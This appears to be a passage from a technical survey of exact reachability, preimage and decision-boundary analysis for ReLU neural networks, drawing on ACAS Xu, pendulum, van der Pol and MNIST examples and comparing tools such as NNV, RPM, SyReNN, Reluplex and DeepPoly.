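No number of samples, including Xiang and colleagues' 8,000, can show that a computed set is too large. Tran and colleagues' results for Property 3 give an idea of how much this matters. The rule holds for 42 of the 45 networks, and their exact method proved it for all 42. An over-approximation by zonotopes proved it for only two, and a tighter one by star sets for 29. In the remaining cases the computed set was too loose to rule out a violation, even though every sampled output would have fallen inside it.

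A test for excess starts from the computed set and checks it against the network. This is easy because each piece is recorded with its input polytope and the map Mx + d. For any input x in that polytope, the network's output should equal Mx + d. If it doesn't, the piece contains a point that does not belong to that input, and the record is wrong. The same set can also be computed with a different program. *NNV*'s exact method, which uses star sets, found the same number of pieces as the face-lattice program in all three cases above (216, 16,179 and 5,066). Equal counts do not prove equal sets, and the two programs come from overlapping teams and follow the same splitting procedure. However, a program that split regions at random or lost some of them would be unlikely to produce matching counts.

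Samples are more useful for proving that a network is unsafe, because a single real output in the unsafe zone is enough. When an over-approximation leaves a rule undecided, Tran and colleagues' program runs the network on random inputs to look for such an output. If it finds none, it reports the answer as unknown.

### Overlapping shadows

If a network has more than two outputs, a two-dimensional drawing can show its output set overlapping an unsafe zone even when the network is safe. Suppose a network has three outputs, its output set is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an output is unsafe if all three values are at least 0.4. The values add up to 1 everywhere on the triangle but to at least 1.2 in the unsafe zone, so the network is safe. A drawing of only the first two values still shows an overlap, because (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on the triangle and (0.4, 0.4,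 0.4) in the unsafe zone are both drawn at (0.4, 0.4).

In a plot of the first output against the second, the set becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unsafe zone becomes the area where both values are at least 0.4. The two overlap, for example at (0.45, 0.45). The only output in the set plotted at that point is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which is safe because its third value is too small, but the plot leaves that value out. Plots of the other two pairs of outputs show the same overlap, even though the set and the zone are about 0.115 apart in three dimensions.

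A single plot in which the projections of the output set and the unsafe zone do not overlap is enough to prove that the network is safe. Any output in both the set and the zone would appear in both projections, so they would overlap in every plot.

Sometimes a different view reveals the gap. In the example, a plot with the sum of the three outputs on one axis would put the set at 1 and the zone at 1.2 or more. If a single polytope and a convex zone do not meet, there is always a direction that separates them. But an output set consists of many polytopes, and each may need a different direction, so there may be no single plot that proves a safe network is safe. This is a good reason to check safety with a program that works in all the dimensions. *NNV* uses one component to draw the set and another to check it.

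### Area and frequency

The area of a figure shows which outputs can occur, but not how often. In the worked network with two hidden units, a quarter of the input square fills the output triangle, and the other three quarters map to two of its edges, which have no area.

If someone sampled 2,000 inputs at random from the square and overlaid the outputs, about 500 would be spread across the triangle and about 1,000 would lie along the two edges. The remaining 500 would all fall on the corner where those edges meet and look like a single mark. Overlaid samples add some information about frequency, but a reader can easily underestimate how many share a point. They also depend on how the researcher chose the inputs; uniform samples from an ACAS Xu box, for example, are not distributed like real aircraft encounters.

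Shading can mislead in a similar way. If a program draws the polygons with a transparent fill, the figure is darkest where the most polygons overlap. This darkness doesn't measure how much of the input box maps to that spot, because one polygon may come from half the box and another from a tiny part of it.

### Different networks with the same figure

Two networks can have the same output set and still give different outputs for almost every input. Reversing the sign of every weight in the first layer of any network f, while keeping the biases, gives a new network that computes f(−x). If the input box is symmetric about zero, it contains −x whenever it contains x. The new network then produces at −x whatever f produces at x, so the two output sets are the same.

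The worked network maps the input (0.5, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.8), while its reversed version maps it to (0, 0.5). The two networks agree only at the origin, but their output sets are the same triangle. If f were a controller that steers away from an obstacle, the reversed network might steer towards it, and a reader could not distinguish the two from any plot of their output sets.

The same is true of any rearrangement of the inputs within the box. An output plot can prove a rule that applies to every input in the box, such as "never give this advisory here", but it can't show that the network gives the right output for each input. To check that, a reader needs to know which input piece produced each output piece. The program records this, but the plot doesn't show it.

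### Pictures of networks before and after repair

All of this affects how one should read the most ambitious use of these figures, which is to show what happens to a network when researchers retrain it to obey its safety rules. Yang and colleagues, in their work on repair, found that 35 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks break at least one rule. Their method uses the exact set to correct them:

1. Compute the output set for each rule's input box, and cut out the part that lies in the unsafe zone.
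2. For every vertex of this unsafe part, find a nearby safe output just across the zone's boundary.
3. Train the network for a while to reduce the total distance between the unsafe vertices and these safe outputs.
4. Compute the set again, and stop once no unsafe part remains.

The basic version needs no training data. A second version also penalises errors on 10,000 sampled inputs to keep the network close to the original.

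The main figures show N₂,₁, which violates Property 2. When an intruder is distant and much slower, this property forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score, which would make it the least recommended advisory. The figures plot the "clear of conflict" score against the third or fifth score, with safe outputs in blue and unsafe ones in red. The program finds the unsafe part in all five dimensions before projecting it, so red areas always represent real violations, not overlaps created by the projection. A safe output and an unsafe one can still project to the same point, in which case one colour covers the other.

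After the repair, the red area is gone and the blue area looks almost the same. The effect is easier to see in the plot with the fifth score, and Yang and colleagues have a good explanation for this. In most of the violations, the fifth score was second only to the "clear of conflict" score. The smallest change that makes such an output safe moves those two scores just past each other and leaves the other three unchanged.

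They compared their method with ART, an earlier method that trains against an over-approximation of the output set. ART also removed the red area, but it changed the shape of the whole set. The contrast is clearest in their figure for Properties 3 and 4, which the original N₂,₁ already obeyed. Their repair left that set nearly unchanged, while ART altered all of it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the over-approximation, which can make a safe network look unsafe and so lead to unnecessary repairs. Tran and colleagues' results make this plausible. On N₂,₁, the exact method proved Property 3, but all three over-approximations they tried failed to. None of the three was ART's, so this evidence is indirect.

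Yang and colleagues measured how well each repaired network agreed with the original on 5,000 sampled inputs. This test is better evidence than the figures that the repair preserved the network's behaviour. The figures alone cannot establish this, because a repair can change the outputs for individual inputs in the box without changing the output set.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
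|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact repair, no training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact repair, with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

These numbers support what the figures suggest, and they also measure how large the change is. Shaddadi warns that the repair does not produce the same safe network on every run, so anyone who repeats the work should expect slightly different pictures of the repaired networks.

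The last set of pictures comes from a simulated rocket that has to land upright on a barge. Its network has three outputs: the power of the main engine, the angle of that engine, and the thrust of the side jets. When the rocket leans one way, one rule forbids the angle and side thrust from both being zero or more. When it leans the other way, a second rule forbids both from being zero or less. Yang and colleagues plotted the angle and side thrust. Neither rule involves the engine power, so the projection omits nothing relevant, and for a single rule an overlap with the forbidden quarter of the plot would be a real violation.

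One figure shows both rules, however, and each rule forbids outputs that the other permits. An output with a positive angle and positive side thrust is unsafe if the rocket leans one way and safe if it leans the other. The reader therefore cannot tell from an output's position whether it is unsafe, and has to rely on the colours.

The figure shows one repair over its three rounds of training, and Yang and colleagues conclude from it that the repair only slightly affects the output set. The average reward in the simulator rose by 6.3% in that run. They repaired three rocket networks five times each, and all 15 attempts produced a safe network, but the change in reward ranged from a gain of 8.8% to a loss of 16.5%. They call the losses trivial, but that is hard to accept for a loss of 16.5%.

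## Tracing outputs back to the inputs that cause them

The preimage of a network's unsafe outputs is the set of inputs that lead to them. A plot of the output set cannot show these inputs. Once a program has the network's linear regions, the preimage is easier to compute than the output set, because the program only has to rewrite inequalities.

### One region at a time

On a single linear region the network computes Mx + d, for some matrix M and offset d. Suppose the region consists of the inputs x with Ax ≤ c, and the chosen outputs are the points y with By ≤ e. Replacing y with Mx + d turns the condition on the output into a condition on the input:

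BMx ≤ e − Bd.

The inputs that satisfy both this and Ax ≤ c are the ones in the region that lead to a chosen output. If there are any, they form a polyhedron. The program repeats the substitution in every region, and the union of the results is the preimage. If the chosen outputs form several polyhedra, the program handles each one separately. It never needs the inverse of M, whereas mapping inequalities forward is slow when M has no inverse.

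In the worked network with two hidden units, for example, a program might look for all inputs in the square that lead to the output (0, 0.5). Every input in the left quarter, where both hidden units are off, produces this output. In the top quarter, only inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 0 do, and these lie on the edge shared with the left quarter. The bottom quarter also adds only a shared edge, and the right quarter adds only the origin. The preimage of this point is therefore the whole left quarter of the square. If inputs were not limited to the square, it would be an infinite wedge.

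In the right and top quarters, y₁ ≥ 1.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. In the other two quarters y₁ is 0, so no input qualifies. The preimage is a triangle in the upper right of the square, with corners (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). The program returns it as two polytopes because the diagonal between the right and top quarters cuts the triangle in half. The second hidden unit switches on or off at that diagonal, which affects y₂ but not y₁. The number of polytopes in a preimage depends on how the units divide the input space, so it is a poor guide to how complicated the shape is.

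### The inputs that break a rule

Yang and colleagues computed such a set for the ACAS Xu network N₁,₂ and Property 2, which covers a distant, much slower intruder. An output violates the property if the "clear of conflict" score is at least as high as each of the other four, so the substitution gives four inequalities in every region. The input box contains 45,606 regions, and the inputs that violate the property form a union of 104 polytopes.

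The forbidden outputs form a single polyhedron, so each region contributes at most one polytope. Violations therefore occur in only 104 regions, about 0.2% of the total. These regions' share of the box's volume could be different, because regions vary in size. Katz and colleagues applied this rule only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn, which excludes N₁,₂, so the result demonstrates the method but does not reveal a fault in the system.

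A program such as Reluplex would return one violating input, which does not show how far the violations extend or whether there are others elsewhere. The 104 polytopes show the full set of violating inputs in the box. Every input in the box that lies outside them therefore obeys the rule, which a list of counterexamples cannot guarantee. An engineer could use the polytopes to test whether a particular encounter falls in the violating set, or to override the network there.

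Someone who only wants to know whether the rule fails can find out faster with ReluVal. The face-lattice program took 92 seconds to compute the output set of the box, then 0.64 seconds to detect the violation. ReluVal, which searches for violations by bounding the outputs over smaller and smaller boxes, took 2.84 seconds, and Reluplex took 396 seconds.

A single counterexample is also easy to check by running the network on it. Yang and colleagues found an error in Reluplex this way. Reluplex had reported that N₁,₇ violates Property 2, which would require the "clear of conflict" score to be the highest. In the supposed counterexample, that score was about 0, while the others lay between 0.18 and 0.30.

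A two-dimensional figure of the violating inputs has the same limits as a projected output set. A blank area contains no violations, but a coloured area means only that at least one combination of values for the three inputs not shown leads to a violation there, so the figure can make violations look more widespread than they are.

### Walking from region to region

The face-lattice program passes the whole input box through the layers and completes the regions only near the end. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) instead finds the regions one at a time by moving through the input space.

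1. Choose any input in the box, run the network on it, and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for the region with this pattern, one per hidden unit.
3. Remove the inequalities that do not affect the region's shape. Those that remain are its walls.
4. Work out the activation pattern on the other side of each wall, and add it to a list if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and go back to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

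The walk reaches every region because a chain of shared walls connects any two of them. For each inequality, the program solves a linear program to check whether it is a wall or is already implied by the others. Before that, a quick comparison with a box around the region removes about 90% of the redundant inequalities.

Step 4 is the difficult one, because several units can switch at the same wall. In the small network with two layers of three units, the region where x₁ > x₂ > 0 has the pattern 110010. Just below the horizontal axis the pattern is 101001, so four of the six units have switched. Three of them have inequalities that describe this wall. The fourth is the last unit of the second layer. It receives a constant zero throughout the first region, so its inequality there is 0 ≤ 0, which doesn't show that it will switch. Vincent and Schwager show that only these two kinds of unit can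 change at a wall. The program recalculates them layer by layer and leaves the others alone.

To compute a preimage, the program carries out the substitution in each region as soon as it finds that region. If the aim is only to check a rule, the program can stop at the first region that contains a violation. Vincent and Schwager tested this on four ACAS Xu networks with Property 3, the rule about an oncoming intruder. They ran every program, including Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a single core.

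| Network | Result | RPM | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violation | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| N₁,₈ | violation | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| N₃,₈ | rule holds | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| N₅,₆ | rule holds | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

When the rule holds, RPM must visit every region, and it takes about twice as long as the face-lattice program. Its advantage on the other two networks is large, but both are easy cases. Yang and colleagues counted 500 and 393 regions for them in this box, compared with 70,631 for N₁,₁. If the violations filled a small corner of a box with many regions, RPM might cross most of the box before finding one.

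If Vincent and Schwager's method, RPM, is interrupted, the regions it has found so far are still correct. Bak and colleagues' program, published in the same year, can also stop early because it works on the most advanced piece first, although Vincent and Schwager present early stopping as unique to RPM among exact methods. RPM has the further advantage that it can move each finished region out of working memory and keep only its activation pattern.

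### Networks that act repeatedly

Some networks take a system's current state as input and predict its next state, which then becomes the next input. Fifty copies of such a network joined end to end form one larger ReLU network, so the same program can find the states that lead to a chosen result 50 steps later.

Vincent and Schwager tried this on a network trained to imitate a damped pendulum, with 12 hidden units and a time step of 0.1 seconds. The chained network had 600 units. For starting angles within 90 degrees of rest and speeds of up to 90 degrees per second, it had 2,781 linear regions, and the program computed them and their images in 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. They then asked which starting states end up within 5 degrees of rest, at no more than 2 degrees per second, after 50 steps. All of these states had positive angles. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides,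 so the network had learned the motion incorrectly. A simulated swing from 30 degrees had looked normal, and noticing the problem from simulations would have required comparing many runs from both sides.

A preimage over 50 steps gives no guarantee about step 51. A guarantee for all time requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. A region of attraction is an invariant set whose states all converge to the same equilibrium, a state that the network maps to itself.

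Vincent and Schwager (2022) build regions of attraction from preimages in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, a longer paper with the same main title. In each linear region they solve Mx + d = x, and a solution inside the region is an equilibrium. It is stable if every eigenvalue of M has a magnitude below 1, because repeated multiplication by M then shrinks any small deviation towards zero. They construct a small invariant polytope around the equilibrium and compute its preimage over more and more steps. Each preimage contains the one before, since a state in an invariant set is still there one step later. Every state in these preimages eventually enters the small polytope and then converges to the equilibrium.

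The first example is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard non-linear system, run backwards in time. Every state inside a certain closed curve then converges to the centre, so the correct answer is known. The network predicts the state a tenth of a second ahead. It has two hidden layers of 20 units and 248 linear regions.

| Steps | Polytopes in the region of attraction | Time with shortcut | Time without |
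|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 5 s | 98 s |
| 10 | 2,525 | 42 s | 627 s |
| 15 | 6,569 | 157 s | 2,280 s |
| 30 | 32,753 | 1,956 s | not reported |

The shortcut relies on the network being a homeomorphism, which means it is continuous, never sends two states to the same output, and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then also connected, so the program can start at the equilibrium and ignore everything beyond the regions that border the set. For 15 steps, it examined 6,898 regions instead of 85,217.

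The polytope count rises steeply with the number of steps. The region of attraction grows, and each extra step also adds 40 units to the chained network. These units cut the same area into smaller pieces.

Vincent and Schwager also tried a standard method with the MPT toolbox. It starts with a large rectangle of states and repeatedly keeps only those that stay inside for one more step, until the set stops changing. They gave up after 200 rounds and nine hours. An advantage of working outwards from the equilibrium is that every intermediate result is already a valid region of attraction.

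If someone can steer the system, the useful set to compute is a control invariant set. From each state in it, some sequence of permitted controls keeps the system in the set forever. Vincent and Schwager computed one for a network that models a pendulum with a motor. The motor could apply up to 5 newton-metres of torque in either direction, and the pendulum was not allowed to pass through the straight-down position. The network had only 217 linear regions, but the computation took 61 rounds and 5.4 hours, and the result was a union of 958 polytopes in three separate parts.

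The set has three parts because a motor of this strength is too weak to hold a real pendulum of the same size still unless the pendulum is within about 31 degrees of upright or straight down. One part surrounds the upright position. The other two lie on either side of straight down, where the motor can stop the pendulum from crossing the bottom but cannot swing it back up. A convex approximation of the set would have to include the states between the parts, from which no permitted control works.

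The largest example is an aeroplane that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. Vincent and Schwager combined three networks into one. The first approximates the camera image for each position and heading, the second is the controller that turns the image into a rudder angle, and the third models how the aeroplane then moves. The combined network has 244,920 linear regions for positions within 5 metres of the centreline and headings within 15 degrees, and finding them took three hours. The program then worked back 11 steps, or 11 seconds of taxiing, and found 28,715 polytopes from which the aeroplane settles into a stable state.

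This network is not a homeomorphism, but they used the shortcut to keep the computation manageable. The set may therefore omit states that also converge, and it may not be invariant, so the aeroplane could leave it for a time before settling. The program also merged polytopes into larger, overlapping ones after each step, so the polytope count here does not match the number of regions.

### Working backwards through the layers

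One can also start from the outputs and undo one layer at a time, beginning with the last, as Forets and Schilling (2023) do in *The inverse problem for neural networks*. To undo the weights and biases, they use the same substitution as before, with W and b in place of M and d. To undo the ReLUs, they consider each combination of on and off units. The input to a unit that is on equals its output, while a unit that is off outputs zero, so its input could have been zero or any negative value.

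In the worked network, y₁ ≥ 1.5 means that the first hidden unit outputs at least 1.5, so it must be on, while the second can be on or off. This gives two pieces, both with z₁ ≥ 1.5, one with z₂ ≥ 0 and the other with z₂ ≤ 0. Undoing the first layer's weights turns them into two regions that extend beyond the input square, and the parts inside the square are the two halves of the corner triangle.

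Like Xiang and colleagues' whole-layer formula, this method tries every combination in a layer. Forets and Schilling found that most combinations led to empty sets in networks with many units per layer. RPM avoids these because it only visits regions that exist. Forets and Schilling credit the basic idea to a 1999 algorithm by Maire for extracting rules from networks. Most networks then used smooth activation functions, for which Maire's algorithm gives only an approximate answer.

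They used their method to test what a network does far from its training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute x²/20, using 100 examples with x between −20 and 20, where the correct output never exceeds 20. They then asked which inputs produce an output between 100 and 105. The correct inputs lie between 44.72 and 45.83 and between −45.83 and −44.72. The network also produces these outputs on two intervals, but they run from 68.46 to 71.48 and from −80.88 to −77.35.

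The network correctly produces large outputs on both sides of zero, but at inputs that are much too far out and at unequal distances. This is typical of a ReLU network, which continues in a straight line beyond its last switching point while the parabola keeps getting steeper. Someone sampling inputs would have had to guess how far from zero to look.

Forets and Schilling also prove that this network never outputs zero or a negative number, because the preimage of those outputs is empty. The network is small enough to confirm this from its weights, since the last layer multiplies nonnegative values by positive weights and then adds 0.33.

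### How complicated a preimage can be

The pendulum's control invariant set has three parts, but a preimage can have many more. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) proves that for every finite union of polyhedra whose inequalities have rational coefficients, some network outputs zero on that union and a positive value everywhere else. The union can have dents, holes and any finite number of separate parts. The result is used in a proof about networks that process graphs, but it concerns ordinary feed-forward networks.

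The proof constructs the network from a truncated ReLU, t(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), which also cuts off values above 1.

1. For each inequality a · x ≤ b, compute t(a · x − b). This is zero if the inequality holds and positive if it does not.
2. For each polyhedron, add up these values and apply t to the sum. The result is zero only if x satisfies all the inequalities, which means that x lies in the polyhedron.
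3. Take the smallest result over all the polyhedra. It is zero only if x lies in at least one of them.

The smaller of two numbers u and v between 0 and 1 is t(u − t(u − v)), so truncated ReLUs can also perform the last step. Ordinary ReLUs can replace the truncated ones, because t(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)).

For instance, suppose the union consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. At x = 0.5 both inequalities of the first interval hold, so the output is 0. At x = 1.2 the first interval gives 0.2 and the second gives 1, so the output is 0.2. At x = 2 both intervals give 1, so the output is 1.

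A ReLU network's preimage of zero is always a finite union of polyhedra, and Sälzer proves that every such union with rational coefficients can occur. A network's unsafe inputs therefore need not be connected, and a search outwards from one counterexample may miss others. However, Sälzer chooses the weights by hand, so the proof does not show that training produces such sets. With N hidden units, the preimage of zero can have at most 2ᴺ pieces, so the network must grow with the number of pieces needed.

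## Decision boundaries on a two-dimensional slice

When a network chooses between classes or actions, the preimage of a choice is the set of inputs for which that choice has the best score. The preimage ends at a decision boundary, where another choice scores equally well. A program can draw the boundary over the whole input square if the network has two inputs, but with more inputs, such as five or 784, it can draw the boundary only on a slice, a flat plane through the input space. The calculation on that plane is exact and often takes less than a second.

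### The boundary in the worked network

Suppose the network with two hidden units from the worked example is a classifier that assigns an input to class 1 if y₁ is larger than y₂, and to class 2 if y₁ is smaller. Each quarter of the input square has its own formula for y₁ − y₂.

| Quarter | y₁ − y₂ | Where the outputs tie |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2x₂ − 0.5 | x₂ = 0.25 |
| Top | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 |
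| Bottom | x₂ − x₁ − 0.5 | nowhere in this quarter |
| Left | −0.5 | nowhere |

The boundary runs left from (1, 0.25) on the right side of the square to (0.25, 0.25), then climbs to (−0.5, 1) on the top side. It turns on the diagonal between the right and top quarters, where the second hidden unit switches off. This removes the term x₁ − x₂ from y₂ and so adds it to y₁ − y₂. The boundary has no gap at the diagonal because the term is zero there, but it changes direction because the term is nonzero beyond the diagonal.

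The same thing happens in larger networks. When one unit switches, the difference between two scores changes by a multiple of the value entering that unit. If the unit affects both scores equally or affects neither, the multiple is zero and the boundary crosses into the next region without bending.

Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, give a formula for the angle of the bend in a network with two classes. If α and α′ are the lists of coefficients in the difference on the two sides, the angle θ satisfies

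cos θ = |α · α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖).

In the worked network α is (0, 2) and α′ is (1, 1), so cos θ is 0.707 and the boundary turns by 45 degrees. The formula takes an absolute value, so it gives the same answer for a turn of 135 degrees.

The bends also reveal information about the hidden units. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) describes attacks on networks that output only the winning class. The attacker searches for points where the boundary bends and uses them to work out the secret weights.

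In the worked network, class 1 covers 21% of the input square but 28% of the area of the output triangle. Most of the class 1 inputs are in the top quarter of the square, which adds no area to the output triangle. The whole 28% comes from a triangle in the right quarter that covers 7% of the input square. Only the plot of the decision boundary shows the class's share of the inputs.

With more than two classes, a single linear region can contain several boundary segments. These segments divide the region into convex parts, at most one for each class.

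### What a slice contains

To make a slice, a program fixes a point p and two directions u and v, and considers only the inputs p + su + tv for numbers s and t. The network is still piecewise linear on this plane. Each linear region that the plane cuts through appears as a convex polygon, and the regions it misses don't appear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and four hidden units. They imagine that it predicts whether an insect can live at a given spot, and they consider only a square of land at sea level. This fixes the third input at zero and lets the other two vary between 0 and 3. Three of the four units switch somewhere on the square, and the lines where they switch divide it into six polygons. The fourth unit is off across the square, so it adds no line to the figure.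 If the third input were 2, this unit would switch along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2.

Computing a slice takes little computation partly because the slice meets so few regions. In the simplest case, the slice is a straight line through the input space. Each unit in a layer can change sign at most once along a straight segment, so a layer with 50 units cuts the segment into at most 51 pieces. Each piece is still straight when it enters the next layer, so the same limit applies to it there. Six such layers can produce at most 51⁶ pieces, about 18 billion, whereas an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. On a plane, 50 lines can cut a polygon into at most 1,276 pieces, which gives a limit of about 4 × 10¹⁸ after six layers. The actual numbers are far smaller, in the tens of thousands for the ACAS Xu slices below.

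### How SyReNN cuts up a polygon

*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) describes a program that computes these polygons. The program starts with one polygon on the chosen plane, stored as a list of corners in order around the outline. It then processes each layer of weights and ReLUs as follows.

1. Apply the weights and biases to the value at each corner.
2. For each unit, check the sign of its incoming value at all the corners of a polygon.
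3. If the value is positive at one corner and negative at another, cut the polygon along the line where it is zero.
4. Check both parts again, and keep cutting until no unit takes both signs on any polygon.
5. Set the negative values to zero and continue with the next layer.

A straight line cutting through a convex polygon crosses its outline at exactly two points. The program finds each point by following the outline until the sign changes, then calculating where the crossing lies from the values at the two ends of that edge.

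On the worked network, these cuts divide the input square into four quarters. One more cut of the same kind, along the line where the two scores tie, gives the decision boundary. In the right quarter, y₁ − y₂ is −0.5 at (0, 0), −2.5 at (1, −1) and 1.5 at (1, 1). It reaches zero 2.5 / (2.5 + 1.5) of the way from (1, −1) to (1, 1), at (1, 0.25), and 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) of the way from (1, 1) to (0, 0), at (0.25, 0.25). These two points are the ends of the boundary's horizontal segment.

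Lists of corners suit polygons much better than they suit sets with many dimensions, because neighbouring corners in a polygon's list always share an edge, even when the polygon lies in a hidden layer with hundreds of dimensions. When Sotoudeh and colleagues tried describing the polygons by inequalities instead, moving a single polygon through the first layer of an ACAS Xu network took more than 0.1 seconds, about as long as SyReNN needs for an entire slice with 30,000 polygons.

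SyReNN is also much faster than Xiang and colleagues' program, but the comparison is not quite fair because that program worked on a three-dimensional set of inputs.

In *SkelEx and BoundEx*, Pukowski and Lu (2023) present BoundEx as the first analytical method they know of for extracting a decision boundary from a ReLU network. Sotoudeh and Thakur had already published exact boundary plots in 2019.

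### Exact polygons and sampled points

The usual way to draw a decision boundary is to run the network on a grid of points and colour each one by its predicted class. This method can miss a strip of another class that is narrower than the space between the points.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) varied one input to an ACAS Xu network, the distance to an oncoming intruder, and kept the others fixed, so the inputs formed a straight line. Their exact method found a stretch of "strong left" advice in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". Sampled points on the same line showed only "weak left". They then applied the method to many lines across the area around the aircraft and found further stretches of unexpected advice that a grid of sampled points had missed.

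A denser grid would have found them, but nobody knows in advance how dense it has to be. On a two-dimensional slice, though, a very dense grid is practical. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a million points take 13 billion, which a modern computer can do in seconds. With one point per pixel, the sampled figure would look almost the same as the exact one, and a strip much narrower than a pixel would be invisible in both. The practical advantage of the exact method is that it produces a list of polygons, which a program can search for every patch of a given advisory, however small.

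Over-approximation is another way to cover all the points on a slice. Sotoudeh and colleagues compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs over a whole area of inputs. If the bounds show that the network gives the same advisory throughout the area, DeepPoly can colour it. If the bounds are too loose, the area stays white. DeepPoly could not colour any of an ACAS Xu slice when applied to the whole slice at once. When the slice was divided into 625 parts, most of the interesting area was still white. With 10,000 parts, the figure gave a fair but imprecise impression of the boundaries.

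### ACAS Xu seen from above

The comparison used eight slices. Each fixes the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and varies the intruder's position. The figures look like maps of the airspace around the ownship, with a colour for each of the five advisories.

| Slice | Polygons | SyReNN | DeepPoly, 625 parts | DeepPoly, 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, slow | 33,200 | 0.09 s | 26.7 s | 421.7 s |
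| Head-on, fast | 30,769 | 0.09 s | 25.2 s | 394.1 s |
| Perpendicular, slow | 37,251 | 0.12 s | 26.7 s | 418.9 s |
| Perpendicular, fast | 33,931 | 0.09 s | 24.9 s | 389.7 s |
| Opposite, slow | 36,743 | 0.10 s | 27.8 s | 436.9 s |
| Opposite, fast | 38,965 | 0.11 s | 27.1 s | 425.1 s |
| Perpendicular from the other side, slow | 36,037 | 0.09 s | 27.4 s | 430.0 s |
| Perpendicular from the other side, fast | 33,208 | 0.09 s | 25.1 s | 394.6 s |

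Most of the advice on the published map looks sensible. The advice is "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and a turn away from the intruder when it is close. But in a band behind the ownship and to its left, the advice is "weak left", which turns the ownship towards the intruder. There are also small patches of "strong left" or "strong right" where a weak turn seems appropriate.

Sotoudeh and colleagues call this behaviour potentially dangerous. It deserves investigation, but the map alone does not show that the network is at fault. The network was trained to reproduce a table of scores, and the table could already contain the same band. The asymmetry between left and right doesn't prove an error either, because each of the 45 networks is used for one previous advisory, and favouring the left may be reasonable after a left turn. To find out whether the network is at fault,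 someone would have to compare the band with the original table or simulate encounters that start in it.

Exact positions read off such a map can also be slightly wrong. The network's inputs are the intruder's distance and angle, and a boundary that is straight in those two quantities is usually curved on a map. A program that converts only the corners and joins them with straight lines leaves out this curve. With more than 30,000 polygons on a slice, most of these errors should be too small to see.

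### Repairing a slice

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the polygons to correct the band behind the aircraft, changing a few weights so that the advice there became "weak right". The network is linear on each polygon, so if the desired advisory beats another at every corner, it also does so at every point inside. They could therefore enforce a requirement on infinitely many inputs by enforcing it at a finite number of corners.

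Changing a weight can also move the lines where units switch, and then the old corners are no longer the right ones to check. A later method, which Sotoudeh and colleagues summarise, avoids this by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which units are on, and the other determines what those units output. The repair changes only the second copy, so the polygons stay where they are. If it changes a single layer, the outputs at the corners depend linearly on the new weights, and a linear program can find the smallest change that meets the requirement.

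On an ACAS Xu network, this repair took less than 22 seconds and did not reduce accuracy on the original data. For comparison, the network was retrained on points sampled from the area that needed repair. The retraining was stopped after more than an hour. By then, the network got 181 of those points wrong, compared with 3 before retraining, and had lost 12% of its accuracy on the original data.

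They also tested both networks on other inputs that the original network had misclassified in a similar way. Accuracy on these rose by 95% after the repair and by 96% after the retraining. Improvements can therefore spread beyond the chosen slice, as Sotoudeh and Thakur had seen with their own repairs. However, the guarantee covers only the slice.

### Triangles between images

A plane can also pass through three images. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. Three images are the corners of a triangle in that space, and every point inside the triangle is a blend whose pixels are weighted averages of the corresponding pixels in those three images.

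Sotoudeh and colleagues used three drawings of the digit 5 as the corners of a triangle and coloured each point by the digit that the network recognised there. All three corners are fives, but the network recognised other digits in some areas between them. The figure shows exactly where the network's answer changes between the fives. They drew the same triangle for four networks and measured three more networks on a plane through images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten labels such as "bird" and "dog".

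| Images | Network | Units, as reported | Polygons | Ordinary processor | With graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 layers of 100 | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| MNIST | 9 layers of 200 | 1,610 | 460,236 | 5.40 s | 1.76 s |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 665,990 | 78.27 s | 3.70 s |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 9.12 s | 4.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers of 100 | 410 | 37,682 | 0.13 s | 0.17 s |
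| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers of 200 | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 25.28 s | 4.70 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 295,888 | 19.60 s | 1.92 s |

A full box of MNIST images has far too many corners for a program to list, but the triangular slice has only three. A second version of the algorithm benefits from a graphics processor because it checks the sign of one unit at a time at the corners of all the polygons together.

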